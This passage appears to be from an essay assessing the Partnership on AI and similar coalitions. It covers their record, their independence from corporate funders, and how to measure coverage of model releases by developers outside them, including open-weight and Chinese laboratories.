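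Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She cited the Deepfake Detection Challenge as one early sign of progress. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but would not name them. On face recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can be most useful.

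Asking for patience was reasonable in 2020, seven months before the white paper came out, but it is a weaker answer now that the recommendations are more than five years old. Claims about unnamed companies are also poor evidence, because nobody outside can ask the companies what changed or why. The Partnership could have asked the companies to let an independent researcher check the claims and publish only the totals.

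Face recognition also shows how easily a coalition could claim too much credit. In June 2020, during large protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to selling the technology to American police. The protests are a much more likely explanation than the companies' membership in the Partnership, but someone who only counted changes at member companies might have credited the Partnership with the halts.

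### Independence and money

In 2020, the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups. These groups had less power than their numbers might suggest, because companies controlled the products and research the groups wanted to change. VentureBeat also reports that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. The 2021 white paper did name its outside contributors.

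In its 2019 report, the Partnership on AI called itself independent and said members would contribute to its decisions collectively but "never individually dictate" them. It also announced a fellowship on diversity and inclusion in AI that DeepMind would fund, with the results to be published widely. A commitment to publish makes it harder for a sponsor to bury an embarrassing finding, but the sponsor can still influence which subjects get studied.

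The share of a coalition's income that any one company could withdraw is more informative than the total share that comes from companies. Suppose two coalitions each get 60 per cent of their income from companies. One receives 2 per cent from each of 30 companies, so it can offend one of them without losing much income. The other receives 20 per cent from each of three companies, and losing one could mean dismissing a fifth of its staff. A coalition that wants people to trust its judgement should publish a yearly list of its largest contributions and any projects that a single company pays for.

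Money can affect the result without corrupting anyone. Staff who need companies to attend meetings may choose recommendations that every company can accept, which will tend to be those that require the least change. An outside evaluator could test for this by comparing early drafts with the final text and noting which proposals disappeared after companies commented. Civil-society members could also keep a public list of their requests to companies and the replies. After a year, such a list would have given both Access Now and Lyons better evidence for their positions.

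### Laboratories outside the coalitions

Even if every member complies, the public may be no safer, because outsiders can release the same tools. If members withhold 20 risky tools and outsiders release copies of 15, the coalition has kept only five off the internet, but an evaluator who counts only members' decisions would credit it with all 20.

A better measure is to pick a technique and list everyone who released a working version. Between August and November 2019, for example, the Brown students, Salesforce and OpenAI each released a language model of roughly GPT-2's full size. The students released theirs first, and they were the only group of the three that had not taken part in the Partnership's project.

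The Partnership had members in 13 countries by the end of 2019, including universities in Hong Kong and Tokyo. However, the number of countries is a poor measure of whether a coalition includes those who can produce a dangerous result. The Frontier Model Forum has much more of the relevant expertise, but its six members are all American. GLM 5.3, the downloadable model that turned Firefox patches into working attacks, comes from a Chinese developer outside the Forum, so an agreement among the Forum's members to withhold such a model would not have affected its release.

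A coalition also needs the developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that norms for releasing advanced models depend partly on open-source developers, and that restrictions may concentrate know-how. Those developers have good reason to distrust a rule written mainly by companies that sell access to closed models. They might accept a narrower rule, such as giving defenders two weeks' notice before releasing a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, especially if the closed companies had to do the same.

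Chinese laboratories might also find advance notice easier to accept than joint decisions about publication, since they would not have to let American competitors review their work. They could send the notice to a neutral technical body. A coalition could then measure coverage as the share of important releases for which developers gave notice. It should count releases from every country, including those by developers it has never contacted.

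Independent researchers are the hardest group to count, because nobody knows who they are until they publish. A coalition can still test whether these researchers could get its help. It could ask ten developers with no connection to its members to imagine they have made a worrying discovery, then record how many find its guidance, how many find someone to contact, and how long they wait for a useful reply.
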